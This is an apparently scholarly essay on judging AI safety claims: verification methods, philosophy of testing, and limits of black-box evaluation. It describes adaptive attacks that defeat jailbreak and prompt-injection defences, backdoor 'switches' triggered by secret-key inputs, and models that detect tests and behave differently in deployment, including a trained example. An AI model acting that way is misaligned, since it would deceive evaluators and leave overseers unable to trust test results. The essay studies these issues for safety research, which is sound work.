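Software can now search for a condition under which a chosen requirement holds. *Property Inference* describes two methods. The first starts from a single input that meets the requirement and records which neurons are on and off. It then drops neurons from this pattern as long as a verifier can still prove that every input matching the pattern meets the requirement. The second runs many inputs through the network and trains a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about neurons, to predict whether the output will meet the requirement. If every input that followed a path through the tree met the requirement, that path becomes a candidate condition for the verifier to check.

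On an ACAS Xu network, one pattern in the fifth layer covered 109,417 of 384,221 known inputs. The researchers also turned some of their patterns into ranges of input values. For example, the network advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is between 31,900 and 37,976 feet away and its direction, heading and speed, and the drone's speed, are within stated limits. Experts on the system confirmed that properties found this way were valid and new to them. Although these conditions are fitted, it seems fair to call them discoveries.

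*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) later turned the second method into a tool, and its proof step shows how easily a search can end in gerrymandering. The tool first tries to prove the claim for a region around all the known inputs that fit the condition. If that fails, it fixes the neuron values to those of one known input. If that fails too, it also fixes the pixels to those of the same input. This last step must succeed, because the network has already given the right answer for that input, but the resulting proof, though valid, covers only that one input.

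Three of the rules in the paper had no exceptions in the training data, yet they turned out to be very different:

- A rule for the digit 2, based on on/off neurons in the second-to-last layer, was right for 95% of the fresh pictures it covered, but it covered only 18% of the pictures of a 2 that the network classified correctly.
- A rule for the digit 5 was right every time and covered 78%, and the verifier proved it in 15 seconds. But it sets limits on the ten values in the network's last layer, one for each digit. It therefore amounts to little more than the statement that the network answers "5" when its score for 5 is high.
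- A third rule was meant to predict when CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, would correctly tell cars from trucks. It used six of 263,168 neuron values and was right for 67% of the fresh pictures it covered.

The rule did no better than choosing pictures at random. The published rates imply that CLIP got 100 pictures in the fresh set right and 49 wrong, so random choice would also have given 67%. The Occam bound from learning theory shows that such a poor result was possible. Specifying six neurons out of 263,168, with a threshold and a direction for each, takes about 155 bits, and the rule had only 277 supporting pictures, so the bound on its failure rate is about 40%.

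*AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) generates both conditions and requirements from data, for networks that help run computer systems. One task was to predict a connection's speed from its last four values. Rules written by people covered about 41% of new cases, while AutoSpec's rules covered nearly all. But 90% of the cases covered by the human rules met the requirement, compared with 72% for AutoSpec.

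AutoSpec also certifies the accuracy of each rule, but it counts a rule's errors as a share of all the data, not of the cases the rule covers. This is a serious flaw because a rule that covers one case in a thousand is at least 99.9% accurate by this measure, even if it is wrong every time. The formula also treats each rule as chosen in advance, although AutoSpec fitted it to the same data. In a task with 4,096 inputs, only 43% of the covered cases met the rules' requirements, yet all the rules passed the paper's check on their certificates.

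We should therefore test a condition found by search on fresh data. We need to measure how many new inputs meet the condition and, if there is no proof, how often the requirement holds among those inputs. The boxes around training pictures fail the first test, and the CLIP rule fails the second. The rule for the digit 5 passes both but is still close to trivial. To rule out such cases, we also have to ask whether anyone can use the condition before the network has given its answer.

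### Operating limits

Engineers often restrict the conditions of use. A lift has a maximum load, and nobody thinks its maker is cheating by refusing to vouch for it above that load. The limit is legitimate because people can weigh the cargo beforehand, a sensor can stop an overloaded lift from moving, and the limit is high enough for the building. Restricting a claim about a neural network to a region can be legitimate for the same reasons.

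In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer present VerSAILLE, a method that comes close to this ideal for machines that move. They argue that proofs about a network's inputs and outputs can't establish safety on their own, because each action changes the situation the network must act in next. Their main example is a network that controls a car's speed as it follows another car.

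They begin with physics and leave the network aside. A set of rules, the control envelope, specifies which accelerations are allowed in each situation. Full braking is always allowed, while coasting or speeding up is allowed only under certain constraints. They prove that a car following these rules will never hit the one in front, however long the trip. The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every allowed action. For instance, a car that is closing in at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to match the speed of the car ahead, so it must always have at least that much room when closing at that speed.

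The safety claim is then that, in every situation that satisfies the invariant, the network outputs an acceleration that the envelope allows. If a verifier proves this, the car can never leave the region that the proof covers. The region doesn't depend on the network's test results. If the network fails somewhere in it, the claim is false, and changing the region to exclude the failure would require redoing the physics. Teuber and colleagues applied the method to a system that tells aircraft to climb or descend. They proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time, and in others they mapped all the regions where the network could fail.

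The guarantee still depends on the model of the world, and the region has to match conditions on real roads. In the example, the car in front drives at a constant speed. If a real driver brakes hard, the proof no longer applies, even though the network still satisfies the claim.

For other systems, somebody has to enforce the condition. A monitor can check each input before the network acts, and hand control to a simpler fallback system if the input is outside the proved region. Prophecy has a monitoring mode that labels the network's behaviour on a new input as correct, incorrect or uncertain. A check on the raw input can happen before the network runs, but a check that uses neurons in the last layer can only veto an answer. Without any check, the proof guarantees safety only if users happen to send inputs inside the region.

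Chatbot developers can also set operating limits, though without proofs. Suppose a company sells the public a model with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and sells approved research organisations the same model with fewer safeguards. A claim that the public version refuses to help with cyberattacks is about the model together with its safeguards, and may well be false of the research version.

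"With the safeguards on" is a reasonable non-local condition, like the earlier one about a filter, because the company can check that the safeguards are running before any request arrives. It also matches how the public uses the model. The condition would become misleading if someone quoted the public version's test results as evidence about the bare model or a copy run without the safeguards. The strict verifier would give the claim no credit because nobody has proved it for either product. That standard is too strict to give much help to a customer choosing between them.

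### Requirements that nobody can write down

The most common criticism of verification is that what we want from a network can't be put into mathematics. Albarghouthi concedes this for recognising cats. Cordeiro and colleagues add that a network works on lists of numbers while people care about aircraft and pedestrians, a mismatch they call the embedding gap. A proof about the number that represents an intruder's distance won't help if the sensor gets the distance wrong. Verification also has technical gaps. Verifiers usually examine a translated copy of the network, and may assume exact arithmetic when the real program rounds its numbers. The standard language for writing claims has no formally defined meaning, and it needs a couple of thousand lines to express local robustness for one picture, which can be written in one line of mathematics. Newer languages deal with part of this. Vehicle,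 for example, can connect a proof about a network to a proof about the larger system that contains it.

A verifier can fairly reply that partial requirements are still worth proving. Nobody can define good flying, but "do not tell the pilot that all is clear when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching" is precise enough to check. Testers face much the same difficulty, since they also have to decide whether a response is safe, but they can rely on a person's judgement, whereas a proof requires a precise criterion.

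This reply works well for aircraft and cars, whose inputs are a few physical measurements. It is much weaker for a chatbot, because "harmful request" has no definition in terms of text. A developer could train a second network to flag harmful requests and then try to prove that the chatbot refuses everything it flags. That claim would be precise, and anyone could check whether a request is flagged before the chatbot answers. But if the second network misses harmful requests in Welsh, the proof does not cover them, and the developer would have to test the network in Welsh to find out.

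## The view that a genuine property survives tests its claimant did not choose

Many professional testers think the best way to tell a genuine safety property from a gerrymandered one is through trials such as questioning a chatbot in Welsh. These trials don't require a mathematical definition of harm, since anyone who reads Welsh can judge the answers. The testers consider a claim good if the developer fixed it before seeing the results and it then passed tests that would probably have shown it to be false if it were. It helps if somebody other than the developer chose the tests. They care much less about whether the condition is natural, short or easy to explain.

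Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that evaluation is a form of prediction. When people call a system fit for its purpose, they are predicting how it will do on tasks that nobody has tried. A score of 80% is a poor basis for that prediction if the test items were easy. Items that look hard can also mislead. Burden imagines a chess program that can beat a world champion but loses to an amateur. A developer who tested it only against champions would see an excellent record and miss the weakness.

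### Risky predictions

The philosopher Karl Popper traced his own version of this view to Vienna in 1919. In a 1953 lecture that became *Science*, the first chapter of his book *Conjectures and Refutations*, he recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler. Adler had never seen the child, but he immediately explained the case by his theory of inferiority feelings. He said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that the new case presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold. Popper objected that the theory could explain any behaviour, including both a man pushing a child into the water to drown it and a man dying in an attempt to save the child. But Einstein's theory of gravitation predicted that stars close to the sun would look slightly out of place during an eclipse, and astronomers would have refuted it if they had found no shift.

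Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one we would have expected to fail if we didn't know the theory. He also held that people have to agree beforehand which observations would refute the theory. Its defenders can always rescue it afterwards with an ad hoc assumption, added just to get around the failure. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he quotes the chemist Joseph Black: "A nice adaptation of conditions will make almost any hypothesis agree with the phenomena."

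But some rescues are good science. Popper's rule is that a new assumption must make the theory easier to refute. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They introduced the planet only to remove the discrepancy, but they also calculated where it should be, and astronomers who looked there found Neptune.

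When a developer adds a new failure to its appendix, it removes a possible counterexample to its claim and predicts nothing. Suppose instead that the developer responds to a failure in Welsh by claiming that the model refuses harmful requests in every language that made up at least 1% of its safety training, and in no others. A refusal in a language below that threshold, such as Basque, could refute this claim as easily as a harmful answer in one above it, such as French.

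Popper conceded that a theory's logical form does not show whether it is open to refutation. That depends on how its defenders respond to counterexamples. The same is true of safety claims, so testers want to know a claim's history as well as its wording.

### Tea and bull's-eyes

Popper called demanding tests "severe", but the philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks he never adequately defined the word. Her *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) gives a weak requirement and a strong one. The weak requirement is that data do not support a claim if the method was practically guaranteed to find agreement even if the claim were false. The strong requirement adds that a claim has support to the extent that it passed a test highly capable of finding its flaws.

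Mayo's numerical example comes from the 1920s, when the statistician R. A. Fisher offered Muriel Bristol-Roach a cup of tea and she refused it because he had put the milk in first. Suppose she tastes 16 cups, with the order of milk and tea decided at random, and gets 9 right. Someone guessing would do at least that well 40% of the time, so the result is little evidence that she can taste the difference.

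Getting 12 right would be more impressive, because a guesser has only about a 4% chance of doing so well. But if 20 guessers take the test and the organiser reports only the best score, the chance that it is 12 or more is about 54%. We therefore have to know how the organiser chose the reported score, because a 12 is good evidence if only one person took the test and almost worthless if it was the best of 20.

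Mayo compares such reporting to a Texan who fires at a barn, paints bull's-eyes around the clusters of holes and presents himself as a marksman. Her real example is a set of clinical trials at Duke University between 2007 and 2010, in which more than 100 patients signed up for cancer treatment chosen by a predictive model. A student had warned that the researchers who developed the model had removed over half of the original samples and kept those that fitted best. Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, at another cancer centre, applied the same methods but kept the training and test data separate, and found that the predictions were no better than chance. One of the model's developers dismissed this result, saying Baggerly and Coombes hadn't used his method.

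Testing a claim severely is not quite the same as fixing it in advance. Mayo points out that researchers can fix a hypothesis beforehand and still test it in a biased way, and that the same data can sometimes both suggest a claim and test it stringently. The developer's claim about English requests may be an example of the latter, because a search through a few simple conditions was unlikely to find a clean record by luck.

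A test can also be severe for one error and useless for another. Testing a model on 10,000 random requests would almost certainly reveal a failure that occurs on one request in a thousand, but it would not reveal that the model behaves well only when it detects a test.

We therefore need to know how good a test is at finding the error in question. Mayo describes weighing herself on three scales before and after a trip. All three showed a gain of at least 4 pounds, and all three had correctly registered three copies of her one-pound book. It would be very strange if they were accurate for books and all wrong about her. Safety testers could calibrate themselves in a similar way, by planting a known flaw in a copy of the model and counting how many teams find it. If few teams do, their failure to find flaws in the real model means little. (Planted flaws may of course be easier to find than natural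 ones.)

Turning severity into a pass mark is harder. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* shows that if the required level of severity stays fixed as the sample grows, the procedure doesn't converge on the right answer, so the threshold has to depend on the sample size.

### Three ways to answer a counterexample

Popper advised guarding against ad hoc rescues. Imre Lakatos, who presented his work in Popper's seminar, studied what mathematicians do when a counterexample appears. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, Lakatos (1963) imagines a class discussing Leonhard Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The formula is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube, for example, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

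In the teacher's proof, you imagine that the surface is made of rubber, cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. You then draw diagonals until every face is a triangle, and remove the triangles one by one, keeping track of V − E + F. But a pupil produces a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another counterexample is a picture frame, which gives 0.

As a parallel, suppose a developer claims that a model refuses every harmful request. The developer argues that the model can recognise a harmful request in any language, and that training has taught it to refuse whatever it recognises as harmful. Suppose a tester then gets the model to give a harmful answer in Welsh.

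**Redefining the terms.** A pupil called Delta says that the hollow cube is a "monster", not a polyhedron, and he changes the definition whenever a new counterexample turns up. Another pupil, Alpha, mockingly suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, a definition that the nineteenth-century mathematician R. Baltzer did propose. Lakatos calls Delta's method monster-barring. The developer could similarly say that the Welsh answer wasn't really harmful, because the information is in any library. After enough such redefinitions, "harmful request" means "request that the model refuses", and the claim is trivially true. The developer will sometimes be right, since graders make mistakes, but redefining "harmful" doesn't by itself tell anyone more about the model.

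**Listing exceptions.** In *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, a pupil called Beta accepts the counterexamples and restricts the formula to polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. When the teacher reminds him of two pyramids joined at an edge, he excludes those too. The teacher asks how he can know the list is complete. Simon Lhuilier and Joseph Gergonne were sure of their own list in 1812–13, but Johann Hessel noticed the joined pyramids twenty years later. Beta then retreats to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. The teacher objects that some of these may also be exceptions, and that the restriction excludes many non-convex polyhedra that obey the formula.

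The developer can list the Welsh request as an exception or restrict the claim to English. The narrower claim may well be true and useful, but the developer can make it without finding out why the model failed in Welsh, and so without knowing whether to expect the same failure in French.

The teacher goes back to the proof to find the step that fails for the picture frame. The proof assumes that a polyhedron will stretch flat once a face is removed, but the frame won't. He therefore makes this assumption a condition of the formula, which now covers only polyhedra that do stretch flat. The frame led him to this condition, but the condition also excludes the hollow cube and the joined pyramids without anyone having to list them.

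Alpha then refutes the new version with a small cube on top of a large one, which stretches flat but gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. This time the step with the diagonals fails, because the face around the base of the small cube is a ring, and a single diagonal doesn't cut a ring in two. Beta guesses that the formula requires triangular faces. The teacher, who has looked at the step more closely, requires only that any diagonal divide its face into two pieces. The faces of an ordinary cube meet this condition although they aren't triangles.

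The developer can do the same by checking each step of the argument. Suppose a separate quiz shows that the model can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones in Welsh. The developer can then narrow the claim to say that the model refuses harmful requests in every language where it passes the quiz. Anyone can check this condition before seeing how the model responds to a real request, and the claim still covers languages nobody has tried. If the model passes the quiz in Portuguese and still gives harmful answers, the second step of the argument is wrong too.

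Only this method requires the developer to learn something about the model. A developer can bar a monster or list an exception without knowing why the claim failed, but this method requires finding the false assumption, which has consequences for other cases. Beta observes that the difference is a matter of degree, because a careful lister of exceptions will also study the proof. The blog post *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) quotes Lakatos's later steps, which include checking whether proofs of other theorems rely on the same assumption. A developer who found the problem with Welsh might check whether the model's protection of private data also depends on understanding the language.

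This method can also produce an empty condition. At one point the teacher says he meant that we should remove the triangles in such a way that V − E + F doesn't change, which assumes the result this step was supposed to establish. The method also needs an argument to examine, so it can't be applied to the many safety claims that rest on test scores alone.

### What outsiders found

Researchers who design defences against attacks on neural networks usually test the defences themselves. Other researchers have often repeated the tests with inputs they chose, and the results have undermined the original claims.

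The pattern began with image classifiers. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten proposed methods for detecting altered images. In 2018, Anish Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted. Seven hindered standard attacks without making the network robust, and the researchers got past all seven. Florian Tramèr and colleagues then broke thirteen more, published between 2018 and 2020. Defences with a mathematical guarantee have held up better, but they need a lot of computation, and the guarantee typically covers only changes too small for the eye to detect.

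Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did the same for language models. They tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden help, and prompt injections, in which someone else plants text that makes the model act against its user's interests. In most of the original evaluations, attacks had almost never succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, and none of the defences proved robust. Against two defences that rearrange or mark the text the model reads, a fixed set of old attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. More than 500 people also competed to defeat defences, and they succeeded in every scenario.

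The original results may all have been correct. They still support the claim that a defence blocks a certain list of attacks, but the claim that it blocks attacks in general no longer holds. Nasr and colleagues picked the 12 defences to cover a range of techniques, not as a random sample, so the result doesn't show what share of all defences would fail. They also caution that success rates aren't necessarily comparable across defences, because they followed each defence's own evaluation method.

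Newer work suggests that the problem persists. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a study of defences that monitor a model's internal activations, calls adaptive testing a prerequisite for credible safety claims. It cites Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler's re-evaluation of a defence called Circuit Breakers. They made three changes to an attack from the original evaluation, and the modified attack succeeded every time against both released models, so the original evaluation had not been a severe test.

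### From 900 queries to 90,000

Most customers aren't trying to defeat a defence, but a popular chatbot answers billions of queries a day, while a test may contain a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to predict from a small test how bad the worst query will be among a much larger number of queries.

Their method relies on the fact that a chatbot chooses its words partly at random. A query that gets a refusal today might get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. An ordinary test records only the refusal. Jones and colleagues instead estimated each query's probability of producing the harmful behaviour, and looked at how the highest probability grew with the number of queries. If p(n) is roughly the probability for the riskiest of n queries, they found that

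−log p(n) ≈ C · n^(−k),

where C and k are positive constants. This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p(n) by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10^(−6), and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and should go on shrinking by a third each time:

| Queries | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest |
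|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

The researchers fitted the two constants to the ten riskiest queries in the test. They tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly by measuring the probability of one particular harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

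An error by a factor of ten is large, but an ordinary test with no failures gives no such forecast. The work also shows that the overall risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

The forecasts depend on the test queries and the later ones coming from the same source. The experiments met this condition by design, because another model wrote all the queries for a given substance from the same instructions. But real customers find new uses for a model, and attackers change their queries when the first ones fail. Jones and colleagues studied neither change. They also checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, far short of billions of queries. A good forecast therefore supports a claim about more queries from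 the same source, but not about the attackers who defeated the 12 defences.

### Opponents with unlimited powers

In Lakatos's dialogue, Delta objects that monsters could falsify any theorem in the world. The same objection applies to tests that let an opponent choose the inputs. A chatbot that picks its words at random gives almost every text some tiny probability, so an opponent with unlimited attempts would eventually get a harmful answer from any such chatbot. An opponent who could retrain the model wouldn't need many attempts. No useful claim would survive opponents like these, and the test would not distinguish a defence that takes a minute to break from one that takes a year.

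Jones and colleagues point out that a search for inputs that cause a failure can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss real ones if it covers the wrong inputs.

The usual reply is that the claim must state what the opponent can do. Cryptographers, for example, call a system secure if no attacker within certain limits on computation can break it, and they promise nothing about attackers beyond those limits. Nasr and colleagues distinguish opponents who can see everything inside the model, those who see only the probabilities it gives to possible outputs, and those who see only its final answers. They allow all three a large amount of computation, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computation it takes to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours isn't secure in the cryptographic sense.

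Many buyers, though, care most about how much time and money it takes to break a model. A school may be content with a chatbot that no pupil can break in an afternoon, while a laboratory that works with dangerous viruses should worry about opponents with far more time and money. Both could use a claim of the form "the model refuses every request that an opponent with this access and this budget can find".

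The condition now includes the opponent's powers. This makes it non-local, because nobody can tell from a request how much effort the request took to find. A developer can also gerrymander the condition by choosing a limit to fit the test results. For example, if testers needed at least 600 attempts to break the model, the developer could then claim that it resists anyone limited to 500. That limit would be reasonable if the developer had set it before the tests and closed the account of anyone who exceeded it. Even then, somebody would have to check that an opponent can't open a second account.

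## The view that no finite evidence can show a property to be genuine

The sceptic holds that no finite list of test results can show a safety property to be genuine, however long the list is and whoever chose the tests. Testers can limit an opponent's budget, choose harder questions and bring in outsiders, but their results will still be finite. The philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) defends this view about language models in the Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He calls alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values, "a fool's errand".

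### Arvan's argument

The argument has six steps:

1. People can give a language model any prompt and put it in any situation, so it could have learned any of endlessly many functions.
2. To know that the model is aligned, researchers need to know how it would behave in conditions that haven't arisen yet.
3. Their evidence comes from a tiny part of those conditions, whether they test the model or look inside it. No language model has ever had power over humanity, for example, so nobody has seen how one would use it.
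4. For every harmless function that fits the evidence, endlessly many harmful ones fit it too.
5. Evidence that fits two functions equally well can't show which of them the model has learned.
6. So neither testing nor looking inside can establish that the model is aligned.

To illustrate the fourth step, Arvan compares "tell humans the truth" with a function under which the model tells the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lies. The second function has the same structure as "grue". The date has now passed and no AI took power that night, but a sceptic can choose a later date, or drop the date and keep the part about power.

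Strictly speaking, a chatbot has only finitely many possible inputs, because it accepts inputs only up to some maximum length, and only finitely many possible parameter settings. Both numbers are so large that this hardly weakens the argument. It matters more that a trained network has no clock of its own, so it can start lying at midnight only if something in its input reveals the time. However, a model that can read the news will usually be able to find out the time.

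### Plus and quus

Arvan also draws on a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work and published in a book in 1982. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", where

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

If so, you should have said 5. All the sums you have done fit both rules. You might reply that you learned to add by putting two heaps together and counting the result, but Kripke's sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. You might also say that you were always disposed to answer 125. The sceptic replies that a disposition shows what you would say, not what you ought to say, and that people are disposed to make mistakes in long sums.

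Goodman asked which prediction the evidence supports. Kripke's sceptic doubts that there is any fact about which rule you were following, even given all your past behaviour and thoughts.

This stronger doubt hardly weakens a safety claim, which concerns only the network's outputs. If a network that adds numbers receives 68 and 57, its weights determine the answer, and anyone can run it to find out what that answer is. Kripke objected that a real machine can break down, so its behaviour doesn't determine which function it is supposed to compute. That seems right, but a safety engineer wants to know what the machine will do, including when it breaks down.

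The puzzle is a bigger problem for claims about goals. If a developer trains a model to do what people prefer, every training example may also fit "do what people prefer as long as they can switch you off". Arvan argues that whatever goal developers choose, they can't know whether the model has learned the intended interpretation until it misbehaves.

### A switch that tests rarely turn on

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives some of this scepticism a mathematical form. The paper considers testers who see only a model's inputs and outputs. The model has an internal switch, z(x), that each input x either turns on or leaves off. While the switch is off, the model gives the same outputs as a safe model. The switch is on for at most a fraction ε of test inputs but at least a fraction δ of inputs in real use. L is the difference in average harm, on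 a scale from 0 to 1, between inputs that turn the switch on and inputs that don't.

A tester draws m random test inputs and estimates the average harm in real use. Whatever method the tester uses, the average error will be at least

(δL/4) · (1 − ε)^m

for either the safe model or the one with the switch. The factor (1 − ε)^m is the chance that no test turns the switch on, if the switch is as common in tests as ε allows.

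Suppose that one test input in 100,000 turns the switch on, but one real request in five does. The model always does harm when the switch is on and never otherwise, so L is 1. With 10,000 tests, there is a 90% chance that the switch stays off throughout, and the bound is 0.05 × 0.905, or about 4.5 percentage points. The true rate of harm is 0% for the safe model and 20% for the other, and the tester usually has no way to tell which model it is. (A tester who always guesses 10% is wrong by 10 points either way.)

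More tests shrink the bound, to about 0.25 points with 300,000 tests. If one test input in a thousand turns the switch on, 2,996 tests have a 95% chance of including at least one such input. More tests fail to shrink the bound only if ε is zero, which means that no test input turns the switch on.

Srivastava gives the everyday example of a self-driving car tested mostly on clear roads and then sold to a driver in a snowy region. A tester who suspects this problem can test the car in snow. For testers who choose each input based on earlier answers, Srivastava proves a much weaker bound, (εL/4)(1 − mε). With the numbers above, it guarantees an error of only about two in a million. The proof scatters the inputs that turn on the switch at random, so no search strategy can find them better than random guessing, but such inputs are on average as rare in real use as in tests.

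Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a switch that comes up often in use but that no feasible search can find. The switch responds only to inputs containing the solution to a mathematical puzzle, which only someone with a secret key can produce. This is a reasonable model of sabotage but not of ordinary use, because ordinary customers don't have secret keys. Srivastava also says that these are worst cases and don't imply that typical trained models contain such a switch.

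The limits don't apply to someone who can look inside the model and detect the switch. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time, both when the switch is on and when it is off. By Srivastava's formula, about 62,000 samples from real use and as many from tests are enough to estimate the harm to within 5 points with 95% confidence. However, someone first has to build the detector and measure its accuracy.

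### Models that recognise tests

If a model recognises every test, behaviour triggered only by real use will never appear in one. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that behaviour in tests then can't reveal whether the model is aligned. The paper's theorem assumes that testers see finitely many interactions and that a model's behaviour may depend on a signal that tends to accompany tests. It also assumes that two possible models behave identically in every interaction the testers see and differently elsewhere, so no test result can distinguish them.

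The conclusion follows almost immediately from the last assumption, so the theorem states the problem precisely but gives little new reason to worry about it. Santos-Grueiro says the theorem is not meant as a universal impossibility result. To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small open language model to follow one harmless policy when told it was under evaluation and another when told it was in use.

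A simulation in the same paper shows how large the gap can be. A robot has to cross a grid without falling into lava. In the tests, the safe bridge always has guardrails. One robot avoids lava everywhere, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first robot failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When half the bridges had no guardrails, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

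Santos-Grueiro also proves that a model's behaviour in tests and in use can differ only as far as the signal distinguishes the two. Suppose tests and real requests are equally common, and the best possible method of telling them apart identifies each correctly 55% of the time. A model that uses this method and does harm whenever it guesses "real" will do harm in 55% of real cases and 45% of tests, and no policy can produce a gap of more than 10 percentage points. Making tests harder to recognise therefore limits how misleading they can be.

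But weak clues can add up over a long interaction, as Santos-Grueiro (2026) notes in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*. A model with a thousand independent clues of this quality could guess correctly about 99.9% of the time. Santos-Grueiro also trained models to rely less on such clues, which reduced failures in the experiments, but says this isn't guaranteed to eliminate them.

### Hardness and undecidability

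A broader argument, first posted in March 2026, concerns any procedure that certifies systems as aligned. Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that such a procedure can have any two of three desirable properties, but not all three. The properties are soundness, meaning that it never certifies a misaligned system, completeness, meaning that it never rejects an aligned one, and tractability, meaning that it runs in polynomial time.

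The argument covers definitions of alignment that meet all of these conditions:

- Whether a system is aligned depends only on which outputs it gives to which inputs. Two systems that always give the same outputs get the same verdict, whatever their weights, motives or history.
- Some systems are aligned and some are not.
- For any finite set of inputs, there are an aligned system and a misaligned one that agree on all of them.

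A definition that refers only to a fixed list of tests is therefore outside its scope. Read literally, the last condition also excludes chatbots with a maximum input length, because two systems that agree on all of their finitely many inputs are the same function. Replacing "finite set" with "set small enough to check" fixes this.

Agarwal relies on a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that verifying networks of ReLU neurons is NP-complete, so no fast method can handle every such network unless P = NP. For systems that can carry out any computation, Agarwal uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every such system, whether it is aligned. For example, a chatbot could run an unrelated program in the background and become harmful if that program ever finishes. The chatbot would be safe if and only if the program runs forever. A perfect safety checker could therefore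 tell whether any given program will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

Agarwal concedes that chatbots with fixed context windows and finite precision fall outside Rice's theorem, which leaves only the hardness result. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, also say that an earlier undecidability result about censoring chatbots is difficult to apply to real models. They argue for a different hardness result, that nobody without full access to a model's safe responses can efficiently approximate how many mistakes it might make on a forbidden request. They see an advantage in this, because attackers can't easily predict the mistakes either.

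Hardness and undecidability results concern a checker that must be right about every possible system. Engineers prove particular programs correct despite Rice's theorem, and a developer can build a network that is easier to check.

Agarwal's statistical argument uses a toy system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if it is above a threshold. The system is aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same answers at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, so a sound checker that tries only those inputs must reject both. With n inputs, a sound checker may have to reject aligned systems whose thresholds span an interval of length 1/(2(n + 1)), which is only about 0.00005 for 10,000 inputs.

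A more serious problem is that the proof assumes the checker learns about the system only by trying inputs, yet Agarwal presents the result as a limit on every tractable checker. Someone who can look inside the toy system can read the threshold directly. The verifiers' proofs described earlier use the network's weights, so they cover infinitely many inputs in a few lines of algebra.

An experiment that Agarwal offers as confirmation has the same weakness. A fast but approximate verifier could certify a small network on up to 49% of the region where it was supposed to be safe, but was inconclusive on larger parts. This network has only two inputs and one layer of 32 neurons. Each neuron contributes one line, and 32 lines divide the plane of inputs into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so an exact check of the whole region would be easy.

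### Bridges, drugs and people

Most of Arvan's argument would apply equally to things other than networks. If a bridge has carried lorries for fifty years, its record fits both "it carries lorries" and "it carries lorries until next Tuesday". A drug that was safe in every trial might be safe only until 2030. If evidence that fits two hypotheses can't give us reason to believe one over the other, then engineers and doctors don't know anything about the future either. Most people will reject that conclusion and say that other knowledge can make one hypothesis much more likely than another even if both fit the observations.

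Arvan accepts the comparison with people. He thinks we can get adequately aligned behaviour from AI only the way we get it from one another, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But our confidence in these practices also comes from past observations, and every past success of deterrence is consistent with the hypothesis that punishment will stop working at midnight. If the argument rules out trusting safety tests, it also rules out trusting these practices.

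Networks still differ from the other cases. Engineers know why steel carries a load and how it fails, and a bridge doesn't behave differently because it is being inspected. Patients in a drug trial often don't know whether they are getting the drug, and their bodies work much like those of later patients. People do behave differently when they are watched, but we have much more experience of people than of networks, and a new version of a network may not behave like the last. On the other hand, a developer can put exact copies of a network in the same situation a million times and read all its weights, which no employer can do with an employee.

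### Counting functions

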